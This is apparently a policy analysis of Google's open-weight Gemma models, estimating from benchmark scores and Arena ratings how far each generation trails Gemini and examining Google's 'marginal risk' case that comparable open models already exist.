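If Google does release the model, the timing won't show whether it was held back for safety or to protect sales. Waiting until Gemini was further ahead would protect sales, but it would also fit Hassabis's suggestion of a one-year delay. Selling the weights to companies to run on their own servers would be harder to reconcile with a safety motive, since Google would earn money from the model but lose control over its use. The best evidence for a safety motive would be a record that the model had failed a test for dangerous abilities,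 along with a refusal to release smaller models that failed the same test.

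## How far Gemma has trailed Gemini in each generation

Test scores and release dates show how closely Google has kept to the one-year gap that Hassabis suggested in 2024. Gemma's capability lag on a given test is:

capability lag = release date of the Gemma model − date of the first Gemini model with an equal or higher score

Google hasn't published a score for every Gemini model on every test, so the formula often gives only a limit on the lag. If a Gemini model from June scored higher than a Gemma model from the following April, the lag is at least ten months, because an older Gemini model might also have matched Gemma's score. If the June model scored lower than Gemma, the lag is probably under ten months.

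Gemma's and Gemini's scores have to come from the same version of the same test, and tests with the same name can differ. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, Gemma 4 31B scores 43.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scores 0.0. Google has published GraphWalks scores for Gemma 4 and Gemini 4, but it tested Gemma on texts of under 128,000 tokens and Gemini on texts of 256,000 to 1 million tokens.

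### Gemma 2

The technical report on the first Gemma models compares them with other open models but not with Gemini, so there is no good figure for the gap between them in that generation.

For Gemma 2, the best evidence is the set of easier hacking challenges. The 27B model, released in June 2024, scored between Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced in February 2024. That makes the lag about four months, or less if Google tested a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemma solved only six more challenges than Ultra, but a four-month lag is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's remark in August 2024 that Gemma was roughly a year behind.

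Gemma 2 was much weaker in other areas. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 55.6, while Gemini 1.5 Flash, the cheaper model in its generation, scored 77.9.

### Gemma 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes Gemma 3 27B as "comparable to Gemini-1.5-Pro across benchmarks". The team published scores on ten tests:

| Test | What it covers | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
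|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 89.0 | 77.9 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| HiddenMath | Unpublished competition problems | 60.3 | 47.2 | 52.0 | 65.2 |
| Bird-SQL | Writing database queries | 54.4 | 45.6 | 54.4 | 59.3 |
| MMMU | Questions about images | 64.9 | 62.3 | 65.9 | 72.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 36.0 |
| FACTS Grounding | Keeping to a supplied document | 74.9 | 82.9 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
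| Global MMLU-Lite | Knowledge in many languages | 75.1 | 73.7 | 80.8 | 86.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 67.5 | 67.3 | 75.8 | 79.1 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10.0 | 8.6 | 24.9 | 44.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 51.0 | 59.1 | 64.7 |

Gemma 3 beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on the two mathematics tests, tied with it on database queries and lost on the other seven. Some of the losses were small, but Gemma 3 trailed by 15 points on SimpleQA and nearly 17 on GPQA Diamond. The mathematics lead looks real, since a model is unlikely to have seen the HiddenMath answers in training. Gemma 3 also beat Gemini 1.5 Flash on seven of the ten tests. A fairer summary than "comparable" would have been that Gemma 3 falls between Flash and Pro, and is better than both at mathematics.

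Gemma 3's lag behind Gemini 1.5 Pro depends on the version of Gemini. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, about thirteen months before it released Gemma 3, and kept updating the Gemini model under the same name. The Arena table in the same report lists Gemini-1.5-Pro-002, from September 2024, six months before Gemma 3. The team doesn't specify which version produced the benchmark scores, but it was probably this one.

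If so, Gemma trailed by at least six months on the eight tests where Gemini 1.5 Pro matched or beat it. The lag on GPQA Diamond was probably longer, because Gemini's 59.1 is so far above Gemma's 42.4 that an earlier version of Gemini may well have passed Gemma's score. The lag would be thirteen months only if the original February version had passed it.

Gemma 3 was much closer to Gemini in mathematics. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 90.9 on MATH and 63.5 on HiddenMath, slightly ahead of Gemma 3 on both. Google had released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024 and the finished version in February 2025, so the lag was between one and three months.

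### Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemma 4 31B on 2 April 2026. Its scores are close to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 2.5* introduced that model in March 2025, and Google upgraded it that June.

Google's own scores in the table below come from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the model card *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), Google DeepMind's later page for the same model, and Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. The independent scores are from Artificial Analysis, as listed in Dataconomy's *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning)* and *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Mar’ 25)*, and LLMBase's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 06-05*.

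| Test | Who ran it | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Google | 84.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 | 91.9 | 10 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Independent | 85.7 | 83.6 | 84.4 | – | Under 10 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Google | 19.5 | 18.8 | 21.6 | 37.5 | 10 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Independent | 22.7 | 17.1 | 21.1 | – | Under 10 months |
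| SciCode (scientific programming) | Independent | 43.4 | 39.5 | 42.8 | – | Under 10 months |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Independent | 36.4 | – | 26.5 | – | Under 10 months |
| LCR (reasoning over long documents) | Independent | 62 | – | 66.0 | – | At least 10 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Google for Gemma, independent for Gemini | 85.2 | 85.8 | 86.2 | – | About 12 months |
| LiveCodeBench | Google for Gemma, independent for Gemini | 80.0 | 77.8 | 80.1 | – | Unclear |

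Small differences in score can change the estimated lag by months. On Google's figures for GPQA Diamond, the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.3 points below Gemma 4, a difference of less than one of the test's 198 questions. Counting the two models as tied would raise the lag from ten months to twelve. On the independent figures, Gemma 4 beat both versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro by a point or two, and the next model known to have scored higher is Gemini 3 Pro. That could make the lag as short as four and a half months.

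The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence because they compare scores from different testers. Google also labels the MMLU-Pro score of 85.2 inconsistently. Its product page lists it under MMMLU, a multilingual test, while the technical report lists it under MMLU-Pro and gives 88.4 for MMMLU. The technical report is probably right, since its MMLU-Pro score for Gemma 3 27B is within 0.1 points of the one Google published in 2025. Google tested Gemma on version 6 of LiveCodeBench, but neither database gives a version for Gemini, so the near-tie at 80 may compare scores on different sets of problems.

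Smaller Gemma models lag further behind Gemini. Gemma 4 12B, released in June 2026, scored 78.8 on GPQA Diamond. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 64.7 in early 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 78.8 that March, about fourteen months before Gemma 4 12B. Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on phones, scored 58.6. Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached 59.1 by September 2024, at least eighteen months before E4B's release.

Gemma 4 was also fewer points behind its own Gemini generation than Gemma 3 had been. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma 3 27B trailed Gemini 2.0 Pro by 22 points, while Gemma 4 31B trailed Gemini 3 Pro by under 8. But gaps in points tend to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100. Gemma 3 got about 1.6 times as many questions wrong as Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Gemma 4 got about 1.9 times as many wrong as Gemini 3 Pro, so by that measure the gap widened. On Humanity's Last Exam, where both scores were far below 100, Gemini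 3 Pro scored nearly twice as high as Gemma 4.

### What the Arena ratings mean

Arena ratings use the Elo system, originally designed for chess, in which a difference between two ratings corresponds to an expected win rate. If the stronger model is ahead by *d* points, then, ignoring ties:

stronger model's win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With equal ratings, each model wins half the time. A lead of 400 points gives the stronger model about 91 per cent of wins.

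In March 2025 the highest-rated model was xAI's Grok 3 preview at 1412, and Gemma 3 27B had a preliminary rating of 1338. With a 74-point lead, Grok 3 would be expected to beat Gemma about 60 per cent of the time. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1508 and Gemma 4 31B had 1451. That 57-point lead gives an expected win rate of about 58 per cent.

Gemma stayed about as close to the top in conversation, even though its rank fell from 9th to 43rd. Rank depends on how many entries have higher ratings, and by 2026 there were far more strong models, some listed twice with different settings. The drop in the gap from 74 to 57 points isn't clear evidence that Gemma caught up. Each rating has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 points, so the combined margin for the change in the gap is about 17 points, the same size as the change.

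Neither leader was a Gemini model, so these figures measure how far Gemma trailed the industry's best models rather than Google's. In March 2025, the highest-rated Gemini was 46 points ahead of Gemma 3, which corresponds to a win rate of 57 per cent. Several Gemini models were rated above Gemma 3 by then, and the oldest dated from January 2025, so Gemma trailed Gemini in conversation by at least seven weeks. Gemma 3 was rated 36 points above Gemini-1.5-Pro-002, so people preferred it to a model with considerably more scientific knowledge.

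The comparison for Gemma 4 is rougher because the team's June 2026 table leaves out Gemini. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro's rating as 1501 when it launched in November 2025, and Gemma 4 had 1452 in April 2026. The 49-point gap is almost the same as Gemma 3's. According to *Google previews upgraded Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting coding gains*, an upgraded Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 1470 by June 2025, which would put Gemma 4 at least ten months behind. But ratings from different dates aren't on one fixed scale. Gemma 3 27B's rating rose from a preliminary 1338 in March 2025 to 1366 in June 2026 without any change to its weights, and a shift of that size could easily change the lag by months.

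### The gap since Gemini 4

Artificial Analysis combines a range of tests into a single Intelligence Index, which can be used to check Google's own figures. In April 2026 it gave Gemma 4 31B a score of 39 and Gemma 3 27B a score of 10. LLMBase lists the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 35, apparently on the same version of the index, and The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports a score of 48 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemma 4 scored between these two Gemini models, so its lag on the index was between four and a half and ten months.

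The index also shows how far each Gemma model trailed the best Gemini of its time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released about two weeks after Gemma 3, has an estimated score of 30, which is 20 points higher than Gemma 3's. When Gemma 4 was released, Google's best model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 57 in February (*Gemini Takes the Lead*), 18 points higher than Gemma 4. Gemma's score rose from a third of Gemini's to about two-thirds, though the gap in points hardly changed.

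Later scores are harder to compare because Artificial Analysis has revised the index several times. Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that a gap between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as differences between the models. Gemma 4's score, for example, fell from 39 to 19 and then to 4 while its weights stayed the same.

| Index version | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Neon |
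|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, early 2026 | 39 | 57 | – | – |
| 4.3, September 2026 | 19 | 30 | 53 | – |
| 5, from October 2026 | 4 | – | 50 | 61 |

The middle row best shows what Gemini 4 changed. Its Gemma score comes from Doubleword, which hosts the model. Its Gemini scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which doesn't state the version but appears to use the same one as Doubleword. Gemma 4 was 11 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34 behind Argon, so the gap roughly tripled when Argon arrived on 30 September.

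Some of that widening had already happened. Argon was Google's first proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class in more than seven months, and Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that the promised Gemini 3.5 Pro did not come out in June. But the Flash models kept improving over the summer. By September, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41, 22 points above Gemma and well above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

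Google then released Gemini 4 Carbon in October and Gemini 4 Neon in November. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Neon a score of 61, which is 57 points higher than Gemma 4's.

That number is less informative than it looks, because Gemma 4 is close to the bottom of the scale. Its score of 4 can be reconstructed from Artificial Analysis's published weights. Gemma 4 gets 0.0 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of scientific work in a terminal, and FrontierCode, which involves changing code in real software projects. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, it has a rating of 378, and the index counts any rating below 500 as zero. These four tests make up 55 per cent of the index. The other tests contribute about 4.4 points, including 2.7 from a single test of factual knowledge.

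The latest index can't distinguish a model that almost succeeds at these tasks from one that has no chance. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 26B A4B* gives the 26B model a score of 4, the same as the 31B, though it was eight points behind on version 4.0 of the index. The gap with Gemini 4 is large. Google DeepMind lists Carbon at 65.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 64.8 on the scientific version, while Gemma scores zero on both. But the size of the gap doesn't show how long Gemma will take to close it.

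The lag behind Gemini 4 can't be known until a Gemma model matches its performance. Gemma 4 31B trailed Gemini by four and a half to twelve months. If the next generation trails by the same range, a Gemma model as capable as Argon would appear between February and October 2027. This estimate extrapolates from only one generation, and Google has announced no such plan.

Gemma's lag behind Gemini is shortest on the day a Gemma model is released, and it grows with each new Gemini until the next Gemma comes out. At the start of December 2026, the best Gemma model still performed at about the level Gemini had reached between March and November 2025, twelve to twenty months earlier.

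### What an average leaves out

Across the ten tests in the Gemma 3 report, Gemma 3 27B averages 56.8 and Gemini 1.5 Pro averages 61.4. The gap of under 5 points makes the two models look more similar than they are. Gemma leads by 8 points on HiddenMath but trails by nearly 17 on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond result would matter much more to someone worried about help with chemistry.

Gemma 4's performance also varies by area, and some of its strongest results are in skills relevant to hacking. Its Codeforces rating for competitive programming is 2150, up from 110 for Gemma 3 27B. It beat the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10 points on Terminal-Bench Hard, but trailed it on long documents. Gemma 4 was therefore less than ten months behind Gemini in programming and computer use, and possibly much less.

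Gemma 4 31B has poor factual knowledge. It answers about 20 per cent of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test in the index. On about 85 per cent of the rest, it makes up an answer instead of declining. In April, the two phone-sized Gemma 4 models had higher overall scores than the 31B on this test, which penalises wrong answers.

These weaknesses probably matter more for some crimes than for others. Someone following laboratory instructions that the model invented might not discover the mistake until an experiment failed, or might be hurt by it. A program that doesn't work usually produces an error message straight away, which the model can use to try again. The same Gemma model could therefore be fairly useful for writing malicious code but unreliable as a guide to making a weapon. None of the nine tests in the current index was designed to measure either ability.

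Google has published cybersecurity results for Gemini 4. Carbon scores 54.8 on ExploitGym and 88.2 on SEC-bench Pro, compared with 42.0 and 83.4 for Argon. Google does not appear to have published Gemma 4 scores on either test, or to have repeated the hacking challenges it gave Gemma 2. The four-month lag from 2024 is still the only one in hacking ability that outsiders can calculate from Google's results.

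## The argument that comparable open models already exist

However far Gemma trails Gemini, releasing it adds little risk if criminals can already download something just as useful. Google made this argument for the first three generations of Gemma. It is a claim about marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the harm from each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability and added up. Nobody can calculate it precisely for a real model, but a simplified case shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that *n* people want to use a downloaded model to commit the same crime. Each succeeds with probability *p* using Gemma, and *p₀* using no model at all. If Google withholds Gemma, a share *s* of them use an equally helpful rival and the rest go without. The release then adds this many crimes:

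n × (1 − s) × (p − p₀)

In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt a crime, each with a 3 per cent chance of success using Gemma and a 1 per cent chance without a model. If Google releases Gemma and they all use it, 30 succeed. If 95 per cent would otherwise have used a comparable rival, 29 would have succeeded anyway, so the release adds one crime. If only half would have used a rival, 20 would have succeeded anyway, so the release adds ten.

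The total is small if Gemma barely helps, so that *p* is close to *p₀*, as Gemma 2's results on the replication tasks suggested. It is also small if nearly everyone has a substitute, so that *s* is close to 1, which can be true even of a very dangerous model. Google's argument that other open models exist is a claim about *s*.

### Where the idea comes from

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk. The paper came out in February 2024, the same month as the first Gemma models, so Google may have arrived at the argument independently. Most of the 25 authors were from universities and non-profit groups, though a few worked at organisations that release or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

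The method comes from computer security, where analysts describe a specific attack before deciding how worried to be. The table lists the method's six steps alongside what Google has published about Gemma.

| Step | What an assessment should cover | What Google has published about Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | The type of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and the attacker's resources | Areas such as weapons and hacking, with little about who the attackers would be |
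| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open-weight models | A general reference to other available models, up to Gemma 3 |
| Existing defences | Protections already in place, such as spam filters and laws | Nothing specific for Gemma 3 or Gemma 4 |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add, given those risks and defences | Hacking and replication tests for Gemma 2, compared only with Google's own models; tests of weapons knowledge for Gemma 3 |
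| Ease of defending | How well defenders could adapt to the new risk | Safety tools and guidance for developers who build on Gemma |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | An admission in 2024 that the harms were "not yet well defined"; no range around "negligible" |

The biggest omission is in the fourth row. Google has not published a comparison between Gemma and a rival open model on any dangerous task, although the claim of a negligible effect depends on that comparison. The safety tools in the fifth row are also less relevant than they look. ShieldGemma 2, for example, is a model that labels unsafe images. It helps developers keep such images out of their apps, but a criminal would not install it.

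Google is not unusual in this. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of how people could misuse open models and found six of them incomplete. They wrote that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong but can't by itself show that open models increase risk. By the same reasoning, an incomplete assessment can't show that the increase is negligible.

They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. But they judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce, many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and there was no good defence. A single verdict on "the overall risk landscape", like the Gemma 3 team's, can therefore hide a serious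 problem in one area.

Later evidence has weakened the finding about security flaws. In early 2024 the paper reported no known evidence that criminals had successfully used open models in this way. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, researchers used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 in October 2026 to attack the Firefox browser. They gave it security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned these fixes into working attacks that needed one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

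Kapoor and colleagues did not offer marginal risk as a complete rule for deciding what to release, noting that their method has no way to weigh benefits against risks and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. The second and third steps of the method use a world without open-weight models as their baseline, whereas Google compares Gemma with a world that already contains many. They allow other baselines, but Google's makes any new model look safer.

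### The US government's version

That comparison has better support in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is an agency of the US Commerce Department, and President Biden had ordered the study in October 2023. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is greater for open-weight models than for equally general models whose weights are private.
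2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from models too small or weak to count as "dual-use foundation models".
3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those that people can already download.

Google's argument is a version of the third condition. NTIA included that condition because a government can't take back weights that are already public, so a restriction can only affect new ones. But the agency added that releasing an unsafe model isn't wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

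Some Gemma models are too small to meet the second condition. NTIA's definition excludes, for example, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, a group that includes every first-generation Gemma model and the phone-sized Gemma 4 models. The 27B and 31B models are large enough to qualify, but they would also have to be good at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or be easy to modify so that they were.

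NTIA concluded that the evidence in 2024 neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence through audits and research, evaluate it, and act if necessary, possibly by restricting access. The evaluation would include measuring how long open models take to match the best proprietary ones.

The agency also noted that in any assessment of this kind, proof that a model is dangerous may arrive only after its release, because most research on open models uses weights that are already public. Google doesn't have this problem, because it has Gemma's weights before anyone else and could run the missing comparisons against rival models before releasing Gemma.

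### Were there comparable models?

In March 2025 some open models were larger than Gemma 3 27B, but of these only DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, rated above it in the Arena table of the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*. R1 led by 25 points, so users would be expected to prefer its answers to Gemma's about 54 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, the same size as R1, was 20 points below Gemma, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, was 69 points below.

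Google's argument held in March 2025, but it depended heavily on one rival, DeepSeek, which had released R1 only in January. If Google had finished Gemma 3 three months earlier, it might have published the highest-rated open-weight model, and its phrase "larger powerful open models" would have been true only of the other models' size.

By June 2026 there were many more. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists seven open entries above Gemma 4 31B, which come from four Chinese developers. Two of them are the same DeepSeek model with and without its thinking mode. The release dates in this table come from Epoch AI, except for GLM 5.2, which the British government's AI Security Institute dates to June.

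| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Arena rating, June 2026 | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 744B | 1475 | 7 April 2026 |
| GLM 5.2 (Max) | Z.ai | 744B | 1471 | June 2026 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Xiaomi | 1T | 1466 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 1T | 1460 | 20 April 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Thinking | DeepSeek | 1.6T | 1458 | – |
| GLM 5 | Z.ai | 744B | 1457 | 11 February 2026 |
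| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6T | 1456 | – |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | Google | 31B | 1451 | 2 April 2026 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | Moonshot | 1T | 1450 | 27 January 2026 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | 397B | 1444 | 16 February 2026 |

Marginal risk depends on what people could already download on the day of the release. At least three of the seven entries came out after Gemma 4 31B. GLM 5 was already available, and so were Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5, which are rated just below Gemma. All three are within about 7 points of Gemma, which is less than the margin of error for such a comparison. So several comparable models were available when Gemma 4 came out, though perhaps not many better ones.

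The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, gives a similar result. Gemma 4 has no score on the index, but its results on science and reasoning tests are close to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose June 2025 version scores 146.7. Among open models, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, GLM 5 scores 146.6 and Qwen 3.5 scores 146.1. Alibaba released an open model with a score of 145.8 in July 2025. By this rough comparison, people had been able to download models of about Gemma 4's general ability for eight months before Google released it.

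The evidence for Google's argument was therefore stronger in 2026 than in 2025, but the Gemma 4 team dropped it from its report. Neither the Arena ratings nor Epoch's index shows whether rival models were as useful as Gemma for making weapons or breaking into computers.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best proprietary models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They allowed for uncertainty by recalculating every score many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations.

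That is a generous standard. If the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also says the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their strongest models.

The lag in hacking ability seems to be somewhat longer. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier internal tests. It found that GLM 5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow hacking tasks, but matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer exercises in simulated networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM 5.2 well behind the strongest closed American models, though probably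 the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. In October, after the release of GLM 5.3, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months.

By these figures, if Google relied on this argument alone, it could release a new Gemma as little as four to seven months behind the industry's best models, because the release would add nothing to what people could already download. Hassabis suggested a delay of about a year. If Google takes that delay seriously, it must have some reason for waiting besides marginal risk.

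### A model that runs on one graphics card

Most of the rival models are very large, so a person who can run Gemma at home may not be able to run any of them. This lowers *s*, the share of people with a substitute, in the formula above.

Google made this point itself in the launch post for Gemma 3, which included a chart of how many Nvidia H100 cards Gemma and its rivals each needed. Gemma 3 needed one, and some of the others needed up to 32. Google was telling developers that Gemma offered something its rivals did not, while telling readers of the technical report that those rivals made Gemma's effect on risk negligible. Both can be true if the people who need a small model are mostly harmless, but Google did not argue that.

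Anyone can rent a large model by the hour, which works for a well-funded group but isn't a perfect substitute for running a model locally. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a company hosting a model knows which model its customers are using, so developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with it. NTIA adds that large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests work. A criminal running Gemma on a laptop avoids both the hosting company and the data centre.

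It is also possible that other small models are just as good, though this was doubtful for Gemma 3. The models closest to it in size on its Arena table were a 70B Llama and a 72B Qwen, both more than twice as large and rated 81 points lower.

The reply is stronger for Gemma 4. Epoch AI gives a score of 144.9 to Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba also offers as a download. It came out in February 2026, five weeks before Gemma 4, and its score is within 2 points of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Epoch also found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best models within about a year. If Google stopped releasing Gemma, other developers would probably release comparable models before long, though Gemma may be part of the reason small models have improved so quickly.

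### When every developer cites the others

Suppose criminals using open-weight models cause 100 serious incidents a year. Three developers then release new models in turn. Each model raises the number of incidents by 5 per cent, which its developer considers negligible.

| Developer | Incidents a year before release | Incidents a year after release | Increase according to the developer | Increase since the start |
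|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| B | 105 | 110.3 | 5% | 10.3% |
| C | 110.3 | 115.8 | 5% | 15.8% |

If each release increased the number of incidents by 5 per cent, the number would double after fifteen releases. Every developer could truthfully say that it had added only 5 per cent, and no one would be responsible for the total.

The problem gets worse if two developers release equally capable models in the same week. Each can say that its own release made no difference, because people would have used the other model. Both marginal risks are then zero, even if the two releases together caused a large increase in risk.

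Open models have improved in small steps. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version scored 142.2, and five of the later releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai scored 145.8, 146.5, 148.2, 149.9 and, in April 2026, 151.6. Four of the five steps were smaller than 2 points, but all five add up to over 9 points in eleven months, more than the average 8-point gap between the best open models and the best proprietary ones. The scores measure general ability, not danger, and the developers may have been thinking about competition rather than marginal risk. But each developer could have used Google's argument that comparable open models already existed.

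Google's main reply would be that withholding its own models changes little, because people could still have downloaded GLM 5 or Kimi K2.5 if it had not released Gemma 4. Withholding Gemma 4 would have deprived honest users of a useful model while barely hindering most criminals.

This is a good reply for a company that is catching up with other open models, but it doesn't work for one that is ahead. Gemma 4 was roughly level in general ability with the models people already had. Gemma 3 was close to the best open models and seems to have been well ahead among those that run on a single card, so Google's restraint could have made a difference there. Developer A in the table can't use the reply if it is the first to offer a dangerous ability, but B and C can use it afterwards.

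Google also has some influence over what other companies can release. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Google joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and dozens of others that July in signing a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Although there are respectable reasons for signing, a company that campaigns to keep its rivals' models available can't defend its own releases by treating that availability as outside its influence. Google could avoid this problem by measuring every release against a fixed limit that wouldn't change when a competitor released a model.

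### If the other models are unsafe, or disappear

Comparing Gemma with existing open models can show, at most, that it is no worse than they are. It can't show that they are safe, and there is little sign that anyone has checked. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but that it apparently did not cover open ones. The Firefox attacks suggest that the best open models are already dangerous in some hands. Such models reduce Gemma 4's marginal risk, since a capable hacker would choose GLM 5.3 instead, but they would also give Google an excuse to release something equally dangerous.

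The supply of rival models could also shrink. All seven entries above Gemma 4 in the June table are Chinese, and in July both the American and Chinese governments were considering restrictions.

The American debate followed the release of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes a renewed effort to ban leading Chinese models on cybersecurity grounds and notes that a ban would be hard to enforce. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists earlier attempts that were stopped by officials who opposed regulation: a proposed security advisory, draft Commerce Department rules, and an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for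 breaches.

Within days, the administration had softened its position. It defended open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology through distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Zhou noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) that by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. In November, officials were discussing a milder plan that would require American companies to disclose on their websites their use of Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

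Even a full American ban would probably have weakened Google's argument only slightly. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, opposed a ban in a company post, partly because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Criminals would keep their copies and could get more from abroad. A ban on hosting would have a larger effect, because few people can run a model with 744 billion parameters on their own equipment. Someone who had been renting GLM 5 might then turn to Gemma, and *s* would fall.

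Chinese restrictions would affect Google's argument differently. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was weighing export controls on AI technology, including open-weight models. Such controls could not recall files that people already have, so models comparable to Gemma 4 would remain available. But if new Chinese open models stopped appearing, the best downloadable models would soon be out of date. Gemma 4 31B was the highest-rated open model from outside China in the June table, so a much stronger successor could easily become the best open-weight model in the world. Google could not then cite competing models to argue that releasing it would have a negligible effect, and would need evidence about what the model itself can do.

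## Relying on tests of Gemini to clear Gemma

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* says that thoroughly evaluating a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones", and that the team would follow this heuristic for its open models. The report doesn't name the more capable model, but it is presumably Gemini.

The heuristic allowed Google to do much less testing. Google had tested earlier Gemma models for abilities linked to extreme risks, such as hacking and self-replication. For Gemma 3, the team chose "streamlined" tests. It sent the model many machine-written hostile requests and had people check whether the answers broke Google's policies. Because Gemma 3 was better at science and mathematics than its predecessor, the team also gave it multiple-choice questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The team rated the model's knowledge of these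 hazards as low but published no scores.

Multiple-choice questions are a reasonable way to screen a weak model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that they cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for a person to cause harm. A low score is therefore reassuring, and a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. But the questions mostly test recall, and someone can partly make up for poor recall by giving Gemma a search tool or a folder of scientific papers.

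### How the inference works

Written out in full, the heuristic is a short argument:

1. Thorough tests show that Gemini is below a danger level.
2. Gemma is no better than Gemini at anything that contributes to the danger.
3. Therefore, Gemma is below the danger level too.

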